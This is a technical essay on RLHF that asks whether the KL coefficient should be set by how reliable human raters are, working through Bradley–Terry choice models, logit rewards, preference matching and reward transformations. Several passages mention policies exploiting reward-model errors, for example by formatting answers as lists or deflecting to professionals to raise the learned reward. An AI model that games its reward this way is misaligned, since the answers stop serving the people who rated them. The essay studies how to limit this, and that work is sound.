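# Should the KL coefficient in RLHF match the reliability of human raters?

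## Noisy comparisons, learned rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers start with a model that already writes fluently and ask people to compare pairs of its answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any answer a numerical score. Further training then teaches the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. Developers usually measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the weight on the penalty is the KL coefficient, β. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point.

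Human raters are noisy, so the same person may choose differently between the same two answers on another day. The standard statistical model of such choices represents this noise with a parameter called the rater's rationality. This raises the question of whether that parameter should determine the KL coefficient β, so that training relies on the comparisons exactly as much as the raters' reliability justifies.

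### What a comparison label records

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual RLHF procedure into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task, which produces the reference policy, π_ref. (In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions; here π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y.) They then draw two responses to the same prompt from this model, and a human rater picks one. This pick is called a comparison label, and developers train the reward model on many thousands of them. Finally, they train the policy against the learned reward.

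A label records which response a rater preferred but not by how much. A rater who finds one answer slightly smoother and a rater who finds the other answer dangerous therefore produce the same label. The size of the gap has to be inferred from how often raters choose each response. It is probably large if nine choices in ten favour the same response, and small if only six do.

Raters often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement between annotators of 68% in the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues and 72% in the instruction-following work of Ouyang and colleagues, compared with 50% for random choices. Researchers in the summarisation work agreed with one another only slightly more often, about 73% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and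 colleagues, 2023).

If all raters had the same taste and all pairs were equally hard, 68% agreement would mean that each rater picks the better summary 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Neither assumption is true, so this conversion is rough. The agreement rate alone also does not show whether raters disagree because they are careless or because their tastes differ.

### The choice model

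The usual model gives every response a utility u, which is how good the response is by the rater's own lights, and assumes that the rater perceives it with some random error. In the version that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out, each utility receives an independent error from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of scale T, and the rater picks whichever response then looks better. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives

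P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(κ[u(y1) − u(y2)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and κ = 1/T.

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Its more general forms are called the multinomial logit model or the Boltzmann distribution. Here κ is the rater's rationality and T is their temperature.

If p is the probability that the rater prefers y1, the odds p/(1 − p) equal exp(κ[u(y1) − u(y2)]), so the logarithm of the odds is the utility gap times κ. When the gap is one unit, a rater with κ = 1 picks the better response 73% of the time, rising to 88% at κ = 2 and above 99% at κ = 5. Whatever the size of the gap, the rater chooses at random when κ = 0 and always picks the better response in the limit of large κ. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), if raters label a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature T lowers that to 75%, which means the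 odds fall from 9 to 1 to their square root, 3 to 1.

The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about how people choose, and it is convenient because its formula and gradient are easy to compute. Under this model, raters' error rate falls toward zero as the reward gap between two responses widens. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time whatever the gap, so they get even an obvious choice wrong about 5% of the time.

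κ also doesn't capture bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linda problem as an example. Most people who read that Linda is outspoken and studied philosophy judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Raters who reliably make this mistake will agree with one another, so the Bradley–Terry model will fit them as highly rational raters with odd utilities.

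κ and u enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every utility and halving κ changes no choice probability. We therefore cannot estimate κ from comparisons alone. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating it requires a calibration reward, meaning a task on which the true utilities are already known. The standard model sets κ to 1 as a choice of units, so this value should not be read as a finding about raters.

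### How the noise gets into the reward

Developers usually fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function r that makes the observed choices most probable. In practice, they minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. This loss does not include κ.

Now take a single pair for which raters choose y1 with probability p, and write d for the reward difference r(x, y1) − r(x, y2). The expected loss is

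−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. The best reward model, in other words, is the one that predicts the raters' actual choice rates. (*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same point by showing that this loss measures the divergence between the frequencies of human labels and the model's predictions.) But the choice model has p = σ(κ[u(y1) − u(y2)]), so d must equal κ[u(y1) − u(y2)]. The same goes for every pair of responses to the prompt, and therefore

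r(x, y) = κu(x, y) + c(x),

where c(x) is a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a constant alters neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so it can be ignored.

The factor κ cannot be ignored, because it appears in the learned reward even though it is not in the loss. Consistent raters produce a reward with wide gaps between responses. Less consistent raters with the same utilities produce the same ranking with smaller gaps, and raters who choose at random produce a flat reward. This kind of reward, whose differences are the logarithms of the choice odds, is called a logit reward.

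If raters always chose the better response (p = 1), the loss would keep falling as the reward difference d grew, so no finite reward would fit best. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a rater who never errs reveals only how the options rank, whereas a noisy rater's error rate also gives information about how much better one option is than another.

This result requires many labels, a flexible reward model, and raters who choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. How well calibrated real reward models are has to be measured.

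### The penalty and the policy it produces

Once r is fixed, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

The KL term compares each response's probability under the new policy with its probability under the original policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the two, averaged over the responses the new policy would give. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

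*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the common reason for the KL penalty, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) likewise says the KL term prevents over-optimisation of the reward. Korbak and colleagues instead worry that, without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect.

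The optimum with the penalty has an exact form, which Rafailov and colleagues derive by turning the whole objective into one KL divergence. For a given prompt, pull the reward inside the logarithm:

E_π[r] − β E_π[log(π/π_ref)] = −β E_π[log(π/(π_ref exp(r/β)))].

The expression π_ref exp(r/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and let π* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z(x). The objective then becomes

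−β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the KL term matters, and that term is smallest when π and π* are the same. Hence the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x).

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and shows that the maximum is unique. The paper adds that practical training algorithms only approximate this solution.

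Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the new policy's odds between them are the old odds multiplied by exp([r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)]/β). Because β is inside the exponential, modest changes to it can change the odds greatly. Suppose the reference policy gives both responses the same probability and the reward gap is 2. With β = 10 the new odds are about 1.2 to 1, and with β = 1 they are about 7.4 to 1. With β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the formula gives odds of nearly 500 million to 1.

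### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the trained policy as the posterior. On this reading, training with a KL penalty amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting a distribution that is easier to handle.

In their appendix, they suggest that the evidence could be that a text meets some standard, with exp(r) as the probability that it does. This requires r never to exceed zero. For instance, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

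On this reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 1/2 counts the evidence twice, and setting it to 2 gives the evidence half weight. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) says that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while no penalty treats the observation as "absolute truth".

This frame seems well suited to asking how far to trust human raters, but it doesn't give a value for β. Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 in the derivation and remark that any other value can be absorbed into r, so the value is meaningful only once the units of the reward are fixed. They also concede that their perspective offers "limited guidance" on choosing hyperparameters, which include β. Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood, since the exponential of an arbitrary score need not be a probability.

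A developer who wants the single best answer to a question also has no obvious reason to treat the starting model's habits as a prior to be updated. Korbak and colleagues would reply that a full distribution preserves diversity and lets users measure the model's uncertainty. The disagreement is partly about what language models are for, so mathematics alone can't resolve it.

### The question, and two uses of one letter

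For any two responses y1 and y2, the odds that raters choose y1 over y2 are exp(κ[u(y1) − u(y2)]), and training multiplies the policy's odds of producing y1 rather than y2 by exp([r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)]/β). Should developers choose the KL coefficient β so that this multiplier equals the raters' odds?

With an ideally fitted reward model, noisier raters produce smaller gaps in r, so the policy moves less even if β stays the same. Raising β because the raters are noisy would therefore correct for the same noise twice.

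This mistake is easy to make because the literature uses β for both quantities. In Horter and colleagues and in Kaufmann and colleagues, β is the rater's rationality, and a high value means trustworthy raters. In Rafailov and colleagues and in Korbak and colleagues, β is the KL coefficient, and a high value means little trust in the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) writes the optimal policy with exp(βr), so its β is one over the KL coefficient, and a high value means high trust in the reward. The name for the KL-side β also varies, from "temperature" in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* to "inverse temperature" in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Here, β always means the KL coefficient, and κ means the raters' rationality.

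Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model and has a single coefficient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that this coefficient is the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the annotators' noise, and that the data identify only the ratio. A developer who tries several values therefore cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether they are changing the assumption about the raters or the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

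There are four main answers to the question.

- Match the coefficient to the raters, so that the policy's odds shift by exactly their choice odds (which means β = T for a reward in utility units and β = 1 for a logit reward).
- Treat training as conditioning the reference policy on a rater's approval, and let the probability of approval determine the size of the update.
- Average the raters' noise away with more labels, and do not let it limit how far the policy pursues what the raters value.
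- Treat β as a guard against errors in the learned reward, and set it by how badly those errors hurt as the policy moves away from the reference.

The argument that the KL coefficient should match the raters' reliability combines ideas from several papers. Korbak and colleagues supply the prior and the posterior, but not the full rule. Rafailov and colleagues link the policy's odds to the raters' choice odds, and Kruzhilov separates the annotators' noise from the KL coefficient. *SP²DPO* (2026) adds the idea that the strength of regularisation should vary with the reliability of each preference signal.

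## The case for matching the coefficient to the raters' odds

The case for matching starts from what happens when we combine an ideally fitted reward model with the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

If raters prefer y1 to y2 with probability p, the reward gap between the two responses is log[p/(1 − p)]. Training multiplies the reference odds by the exponential of this gap over β, which is p/(1 − p) to the power 1/β. Therefore

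π*(y1 | x)/π*(y2 | x) = [π_ref(y1 | x)/π_ref(y2 | x)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves this for RLHF and DPO. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the data contain their true choice rates, and that training reaches the exact optimum. At β = 1 the exponent is 1, so training multiplies the policy's odds by exactly the raters' choice odds.

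If p = 0.75, the choice odds are 3 to 1. At β = 1, a policy that started out even between the two responses gives y1 75% of the time. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is 3² = 9, and the policy gives y1 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 3^10 = 59,049, and y2 almost never appears. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

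The raters in this example had a moderate preference, and their choices don't support odds of 59,049 to 1. Slocum and colleagues give two cases where such sharpening does harm. In the first, people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, but a policy with a small β can still settle on one of them nearly every time. In the second, 60% of the preferred solutions to a hard geometry problem use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. If the reference policy uses each method equally often, a policy trained with β = 0.1 uses the synthetic method about 98% of the time, so ten attempts have only about a 16% chance of including a coordinate solution. At β = 1 the chance is above 99%, which matters a lot if only coordinates work.

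Matching can preserve the reference policy's mistakes. Suppose the reference policy favours the worse of two answers by 10 to 1, while raters favour the better one by 3 to 1. The matched policy still favours the worse answer by 10 to 3, and only a β below about 0.48 would reverse the order. A defender of matching can accept this if the reference odds are evidence about which answer is better, but less easily if the reference model gives one answer a higher probability merely because it is shorter.

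The identity also describes an optimum, and trained models may fall far short of it. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the response most raters prefer than to the alternative. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, did so for 42% of the pairs in one validation set. An exact optimum would have done so for 99% at the median of the β values they tried. They also found that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. A developer who sets β to 1 to match the raters' odds therefore still has to check how close training came to that target.

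### One rule in two units

The matching rule sets β = T for a reward in utility units and β = 1 for a logit reward, which is already divided by T. Noisier raters therefore require a larger β only if the reward is in utility units.

Setting β = T on a logit reward corrects for the noise twice, so the multiplier becomes exp([u(y1) − u(y2)]/T²). If raters have T = 2 and the utility gap is 2, their choice odds are e, or about 2.7 to 1, but the policy shifts by only about 1.6 to 1. If T = 0.5 and the gap is 1, the choice odds are about 7.4 to 1 and the policy shifts by about 55 to 1. The error therefore makes the policy shift too little when T is above 1 and too much when T is below 1.

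*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the softmax policy, which chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value, from axioms about rational choice. None of those axioms fixes the temperature, and Pitis considers any claim about the "right" temperature vacuous until someone fixes the scale of the reward. This can seem to rule out any rule for setting the KL coefficient.

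The matching rule still holds because raters' choice rates fix the reward's scale. If raters choose one response over another 3 to 1, tripling a logit reward makes it predict 27 to 1, and new comparisons would reveal the error. The rule requires differences in reward to equal the log odds of raters' choices. When they don't, β can end up correcting the reward's scale as well as setting the KL penalty.

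### The rater that a coefficient of 1 imitates

We can understand β = 1 more concretely through *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), in which Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues study what happens when people pick their favourite outputs from a generative model and developers train the next model on the picks. One of their motivating examples is Midjourney, which generates four images for each prompt and lets the user enlarge one. They assume that the user picks one of K samples with probability proportional to exp(r), which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to larger sets.

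On average, a response y turns up K times as often in K draws as in one. Once there, it wins with probability exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the whole sample. As K grows, that sum approaches K times the average of exp(r) under the reference policy. The two factors of K cancel, and the picks follow

π_ref(y) exp(r(y))/E_ref[exp(r)],

which is the optimal policy at β = 1. The matched policy therefore answers like a rater who reads a very large number of the reference model's responses and picks one, with the same noise as in the pairwise comparisons. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) proves the same limit with a rationality factor multiplying the reward. In that version the picks follow π_ref exp(κu), up to a constant, and this is the β = T form of the rule.

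Ferbach and colleagues also show that t rounds of picking and retraining are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t, since each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r) again. β = 0.1 therefore corresponds to ten rounds. I think this is the clearest illustration of the problem that matching is meant to avoid, because the later rounds add no new opinions about any response and only reapply the same preferences to a model they have already shaped.

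The effect is milder with small samples. When a rater picks from K responses, no response can become more than K times as probable as before, so Midjourney's four images allow at most a fourfold increase per round. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and raters prefer y1 with probability 0.75. If a rater picks from two random draws, both draws are the same response half the time, so y1 gets 62.5% of the picks. This share approaches 75% as the sample grows.

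A developer can approximate the large-sample rater without training a new policy by using *soft best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities given by a softmax of their rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between this procedure and the optimal KL-regularised policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The argument from the imaginary rater assumes that raters who fit the Bradley–Terry model on pairs would also follow a softmax when choosing from a list of a thousand. They might not, even if their fit on pairs is perfect, and pairwise comparisons cannot test this. Pitis notes that his axioms require the softmax only when there are at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the value gap satisfies his condition on choice probabilities.

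### Preference matching and preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues (2024) want the policy itself to reproduce the preferences in the reward model, which is a stronger requirement than a matched shift. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to the University of Pennsylvania.

For example, if raters split 51 to 49 between two answers, a policy that maximises the reward with no penalty always gives the first answer, even though raters barely prefer it. A KL penalty reduces this effect. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the trained policy gives the first answer 98% of the time at β = 0.01, 60% at β = 0.1 and 51% at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues conclude that if the reward is exact, any β other than 1 distorts the preferences it contains.

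Xiao and colleagues also argue that β = 1 is not enough, because the reference policy almost never gives the two responses equal probability. If it favours y2 by 99 to 1 and raters favour y1 by 3 to 1, the trained policy at β = 1 gives y1 only about 3% of the time. If the reference policy gives y1 zero probability, no reward can raise it. They call this preference collapse.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) has since used the term in a second sense, for what happens without KL regularisation, when the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The two failures need opposite remedies. In the 99-to-1 example, lowering β to 0.1 raises y1's probability from 3% to 99.8%, which fixes the first kind of collapse but nearly causes the second.

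Xiao and colleagues' own remedy is to replace the KL penalty. They define a preference-matching policy as one with π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y))/Σ exp(r(x, y′)), where the sum runs over all responses y′. The reference policy does not appear. They then look for a function R such that maximising E_π[r + R(π)] produces this policy. At the maximum, each response must satisfy

r + R(π) + πR′(π) = constant.

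For a preference-matching policy, r equals log π plus a constant, and R(π) + πR′(π) is the derivative of πR(π). So the derivative of πR(π) must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C1 + C2/π.

The last two terms contribute the same amount for every policy, which leaves −log π. Its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its answers. So the regulariser that matches preferences exactly is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1.

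Later work suggests that changing the regulariser has no easy substitute. Game-theoretic methods train a policy to win comparisons against a competing policy. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no smooth transformation of the preference probabilities lets these methods achieve exact preference matching.

### What happened when they tried it

The pure entropy bonus failed badly on one of the two models that Xiao and colleagues trained. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds its own text predictable, and they treat a low score as a sign of natural writing. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 7 after ordinary RLHF and 2,344 after preference matching. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 5.48 and 7.15. Xiao and colleagues suspect the cause is the enormous number of possible responses, nearly all of them gibberish. A reward model that has never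 seen gibberish may not score it low enough, and without a reference policy nothing else penalizes it.

They therefore brought back the reference policy in a smaller role. Their conditional version applies the entropy bonus to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model and the KL penalty to the rest. To test it, they split a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into 20% for initial fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. They then generated two responses to each test prompt and computed the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference for the two and the reward model's, where a lower value means a closer match.

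The table gives this divergence for ordinary RLHF and for the best conditional version at each β. The second column shows what the metric requires of the policy when raters split 3 to 1, assuming an exact logit reward.

| β | Target odds | Llama-2-7B: ordinary | Llama-2-7B: conditional | OPT-1.3B: ordinary | OPT-1.3B: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
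| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The target changes with β because Xiao and colleagues use r/β as the reward in both training and the metric. Ordinary RLHF on Llama-2-7B scores better at β = 0.1 than at β = 1, but the score at β = 0.1 measures closeness to a much sharper version of the raters' preferences, not to the preferences themselves. So only comparisons within a row are fair. The improvement of 29% to 41% in the paper's abstract matches the results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, which have different targets. Across all six comparisons, the improvement ranges from 13% to 41%.

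The conditional version does better in every row, so the new regulariser works as its designers intended on this metric, but the metric compares the policy with a reward model, not with people. The method also had side effects. At β = 1 on Llama-2-7B, the best conditional version's answers were more than twice as long as those from ordinary RLHF (an average of 254 compared with 108). Its entropy was also lower (0.79 compared with 1.05), which is odd for a method built on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates on responses that already have high probability under the reference model.

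Ordinary RLHF with a KL coefficient of β = 1, which matches the raters' odds, barely moved Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B from the reference model. The measured KL divergence was 0.01 for Llama-2-7B and 0.00 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 0.05 and 0.02 at β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues also found that Llama-2-7B's reference probabilities for a pair of responses were usually close to 0 or 1, perhaps because the probability of a text falls steeply with its length. If the reference odds are a million to one, a shift of 3 to 1 makes little difference to those probabilities.

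### Matching the shift or matching the result

Two different goals lead to β = 1. Xiao and colleagues want the policy's final odds to equal the raters' odds. Under a KL penalty, this happens only if β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform over the responses. The other goal is for training to multiply the reference policy's odds by the raters' odds, which β = 1 achieves with any reference policy that gives both responses some probability. This second goal fits the Bayesian reading of RLHF, in which what Xiao and colleagues call bias is the intended effect of the prior.

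Slocum and colleagues make it possible to see both goals in one formula. The KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The cross-entropy part penalises responses that the reference model finds improbable, and the entropy part rewards variety. Ordinary RLHF gives both parts the weight β. If we give the entropy a weight a and the cross-entropy a weight b, the optimal policy is proportional to

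π_ref(y | x)^(b/a) × exp(r(x, y)/a).

Setting a = b = β recovers ordinary RLHF, and setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives preference matching. The raters' odds are raised to the power 1/a, so b doesn't affect how much weight they get. The matching argument therefore fixes the weight on entropy, a, at 1 but leaves the weight on the prior, b, open. A developer who distrusts the reference policy could lower b and still use the raters' odds unchanged. A single KL coefficient doesn't allow this because it sets both weights to the same value.

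Slocum and colleagues favour more diverse outputs, but they found that a = 1 was too high in their experiments, which included training Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same kind of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The best results came from weights between the usual small β and 1, and quality fell as a rose further. They suggest that noise in the labels may be one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in that dataset, and much of the disagreement may be random error. If so, sharpening the odds works rather like taking a majority vote, while a policy that reproduces the raters' odds would also reproduce their mistakes. Choice odds separate taste from carelessness no better than agreement rates do, so we can't use them to decide whether to preserve a 3-to-1 split.

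### Ten ways of saying the same thing

Another objection concerns the softmax rater as an ideal. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, of which ten are paraphrases of one another and one makes a different point. A softmax gives each response the same probability, so the paraphrases get 91% between them and the different answer gets 9%. The split depends on how many ways there are to phrase each answer, which has nothing to do with what raters value. (Economists know this as the red bus/blue bus problem.)

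This problem is worst for preference matching without a reference policy, which treats every distinct string as a separate option. With β = 1 and a KL penalty, responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model. If the reference model divides its probability evenly between the two points, the ten paraphrases share 50% and the other answer keeps its 50%. More generally, training multiplies the odds between two groups of responses by the ratio of their average values of exp(r), regardless of how many responses each group contains.

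This reply depends on the quality of the reference policy. If the reference model already gives the paraphrases 91%, β = 1 will preserve that imbalance, and so will β = 0.1 if the rewards are equal. Near-duplicates can also cause errors earlier, in the reward model. Pitis cites work by Xu and colleagues (2023) in which a Bradley–Terry reward model misranks responses when one category contains many near-copies. He proposes grouping similar responses and applying the softmax first between groups and then within them, each with its own temperature. As far as he knows, nobody has developed this for RLHF. It would also complicate the matching rule, because a single β could not represent both temperatures.

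### Is matching a goal at all?

Some researchers think the usual RLHF objective needs replacing because it has no target distribution. Yun, Kim and colleagues argue in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* that the objective lacks theoretical justification and encourages deterministic solutions. They treat alignment as learning a target distribution from comparisons.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, take nearly the opposite position. They ask which ways of scoring a model follow from comparison data alone, and set two conditions. First, when two single responses are compared, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's. Second, if a model mixes two strategies, its score must be the average of their scores, weighted by how often it uses each. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both conditions. Win rate is how often raters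 prefer the model's responses to those of a fixed competitor, and the preference probabilities may be rescaled before it is calculated.

Matching does poorly by this standard. In the earlier example with two responses and p = 0.75, a policy that always gives y1 wins 62.5% of comparisons against a competitor that gives each response half the time, counting a tie as half a win. The matched policy, which gives y1 three times in four, wins 56.25%, so it gets only half of the available improvement over 50%, the competitor's score against itself.

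But the result depends on the averaging condition, which excludes any value for variety. If a mixed policy must score the average of its parts, no mixture can beat its best part. The condition seems right for a user who asks once and wants the answer most people would prefer, but wrong for the geometry problem. There, a user can make ten attempts and needs only one to succeed, so a second method is worth having even though raters like it less.

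## The case for conditioning on a rater's approval

The Bayesian reading of RLHF offers another way to set β. It treats exp(r/β) as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, which is the probability of an observed event given the response. There should therefore be an event whose probability is proportional to exp(r/β). Identifying that event would also determine β, because the event's probability is fixed and changing β would raise exp(r/β) to a different power.

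### The optimality variable

The usual candidate comes from control as inference, a framework that treats choosing an action as probabilistic inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a binary variable O to the decision problem. O = 1 means that the action is "optimal", and the probability that O = 1 is exp(r). Korbak and colleagues took from this the idea of a standard that a text meets with probability exp(r).

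Levine considers it a mild assumption that r never exceeds zero, since subtracting the largest reward from every reward leaves the policy unchanged. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) make the same shift in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, but concede that calling exp(r/β) a likelihood is "informal" when the reward has no upper bound.

More fundamentally, O doesn't describe anything a rater did. Levine grants that its definition may look "peculiar and arbitrary", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the exponential form a modelling assumption, not a derivation from first principles. O can't determine β either. Since the reward can absorb any β, every β has its own optimality variable, and no observation supports one over another.

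*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) goes further. It argues that if O = 1 means that the optimal policy would take this action, exp(r) is the wrong probability for it, and the resulting posteriors can be arbitrarily poor. The paper is mainly about agents that must explore to discover which actions are good, and a policy trained on a fixed reward model is not in that situation. But the point about the meaning of O = 1 still applies, because once the rewards are known, the best response is optimal with probability 1 and every worse one with probability 0.

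Ferbach and colleagues showed that a rater who picks from a very large sample of the reference model's responses picks each with probability proportional to exp(r). Conditioning on a response being picked this way gives β = 1 a proper Bayesian interpretation, but the event is hypothetical, since raters usually compare two responses.

### Beating a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, first define the event and then derive the reward from it. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to y_ref, a fixed reference response to the same prompt. y_ref is a particular text, not the reference policy. For a harmlessness reward, it might be "I am unable to answer that question".

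Let G = 1 mean that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, the reference policy conditioned on goodness is

π(y | x, G = 1) ∝ π_ref(y | x) P(G = 1 | x, y).

RLHF with a KL coefficient of 1 produces π_ref times the exponential of whatever reward it maximises. For the two to agree, that reward must be log P(G = 1 | x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers y to y_ref with probability σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reward of y_ref. So the reward to maximise is

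log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

This is the paper's theorem. The unknown constant c(x) in the learned reward cancels in the subtraction. The new reward is also the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero and meets the bound on the optimality variable without adjustment.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. The responses' raw rewards differ by log 999 − log 99, so at β = 1 training on the raw reward multiplies the odds in favour of the second response by about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the responses instead beat the reference 0.1% and 1% of the time, training on either reward multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by about 10.

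They argue that a factor of 10 is far too much, because a person would see little difference between two responses that are both much better than a good reference. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model they assume, under which raters comparing the two responses directly would choose the second 91% of the time. The smaller shift could be defended on the grounds that the learned reward can't reliably distinguish 99% from 99.9%, as Wang and colleagues also suggest, or that raters may consistently notice a difference that matters little. A developer who rejects both defences should conclude that conditioning on approval discards a clear preference.

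The raw reward is a limiting case of the transformed one. When r is far below r_ref, log σ(r − r_ref) is almost exactly r − r_ref. So as the reference response improves until it is far better than every other response, the approval policy approaches the policy that shifts by the raters' choice odds. Matching at β = 1 therefore amounts to conditioning on the rare event that a rater prefers a response to a much better reference.

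At the other extreme, the rival could be a random response from the reference policy. Raters make this comparison when they label two of the model's own answers, and conditioning on a win gives the distribution of the winning answers. A developer could approximate that distribution without a reward model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. This is the earlier case of a rater who picks from two random draws, where y1 got 62.5% of the picks, compared with 75% under matching.

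### What the experiments compared

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on Anthropic's public comparisons of chatbot answers, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half for reinforcement learning. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred answers in the helpfulness set.

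For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations on "I can't answer that". Helpfulness has no obvious stock answer, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and trained a model to predict the 85th percentile of their rewards. They used this prediction as the reference reward.

They trained policies with a range of KL coefficients and compared the raw and transformed rewards at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This held under two evaluators, a prompted PaLM-2 model and a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. The larger reward model could share some of the first model's errors.

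The policies also differed in the way the theory predicts. With the transformed reward, fewer responses had very low or very high rewards. Policies trained on the raw reward more often formatted helpful answers as lists and responded to harmful requests by suggesting a therapist, lawyer or other professional. Both patterns raise the learned reward without necessarily improving the answer.

Neither half of the transformation worked alone. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since shifting each prompt's rewards by a constant doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref did worse than using the raw reward.

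These results support a reward that levels off, but they are weaker evidence for conditioning on a rater's approval. A reward that stops growing above some threshold reduces what the policy can gain by exploiting the reward model's errors, even if the threshold has no Bayesian meaning.

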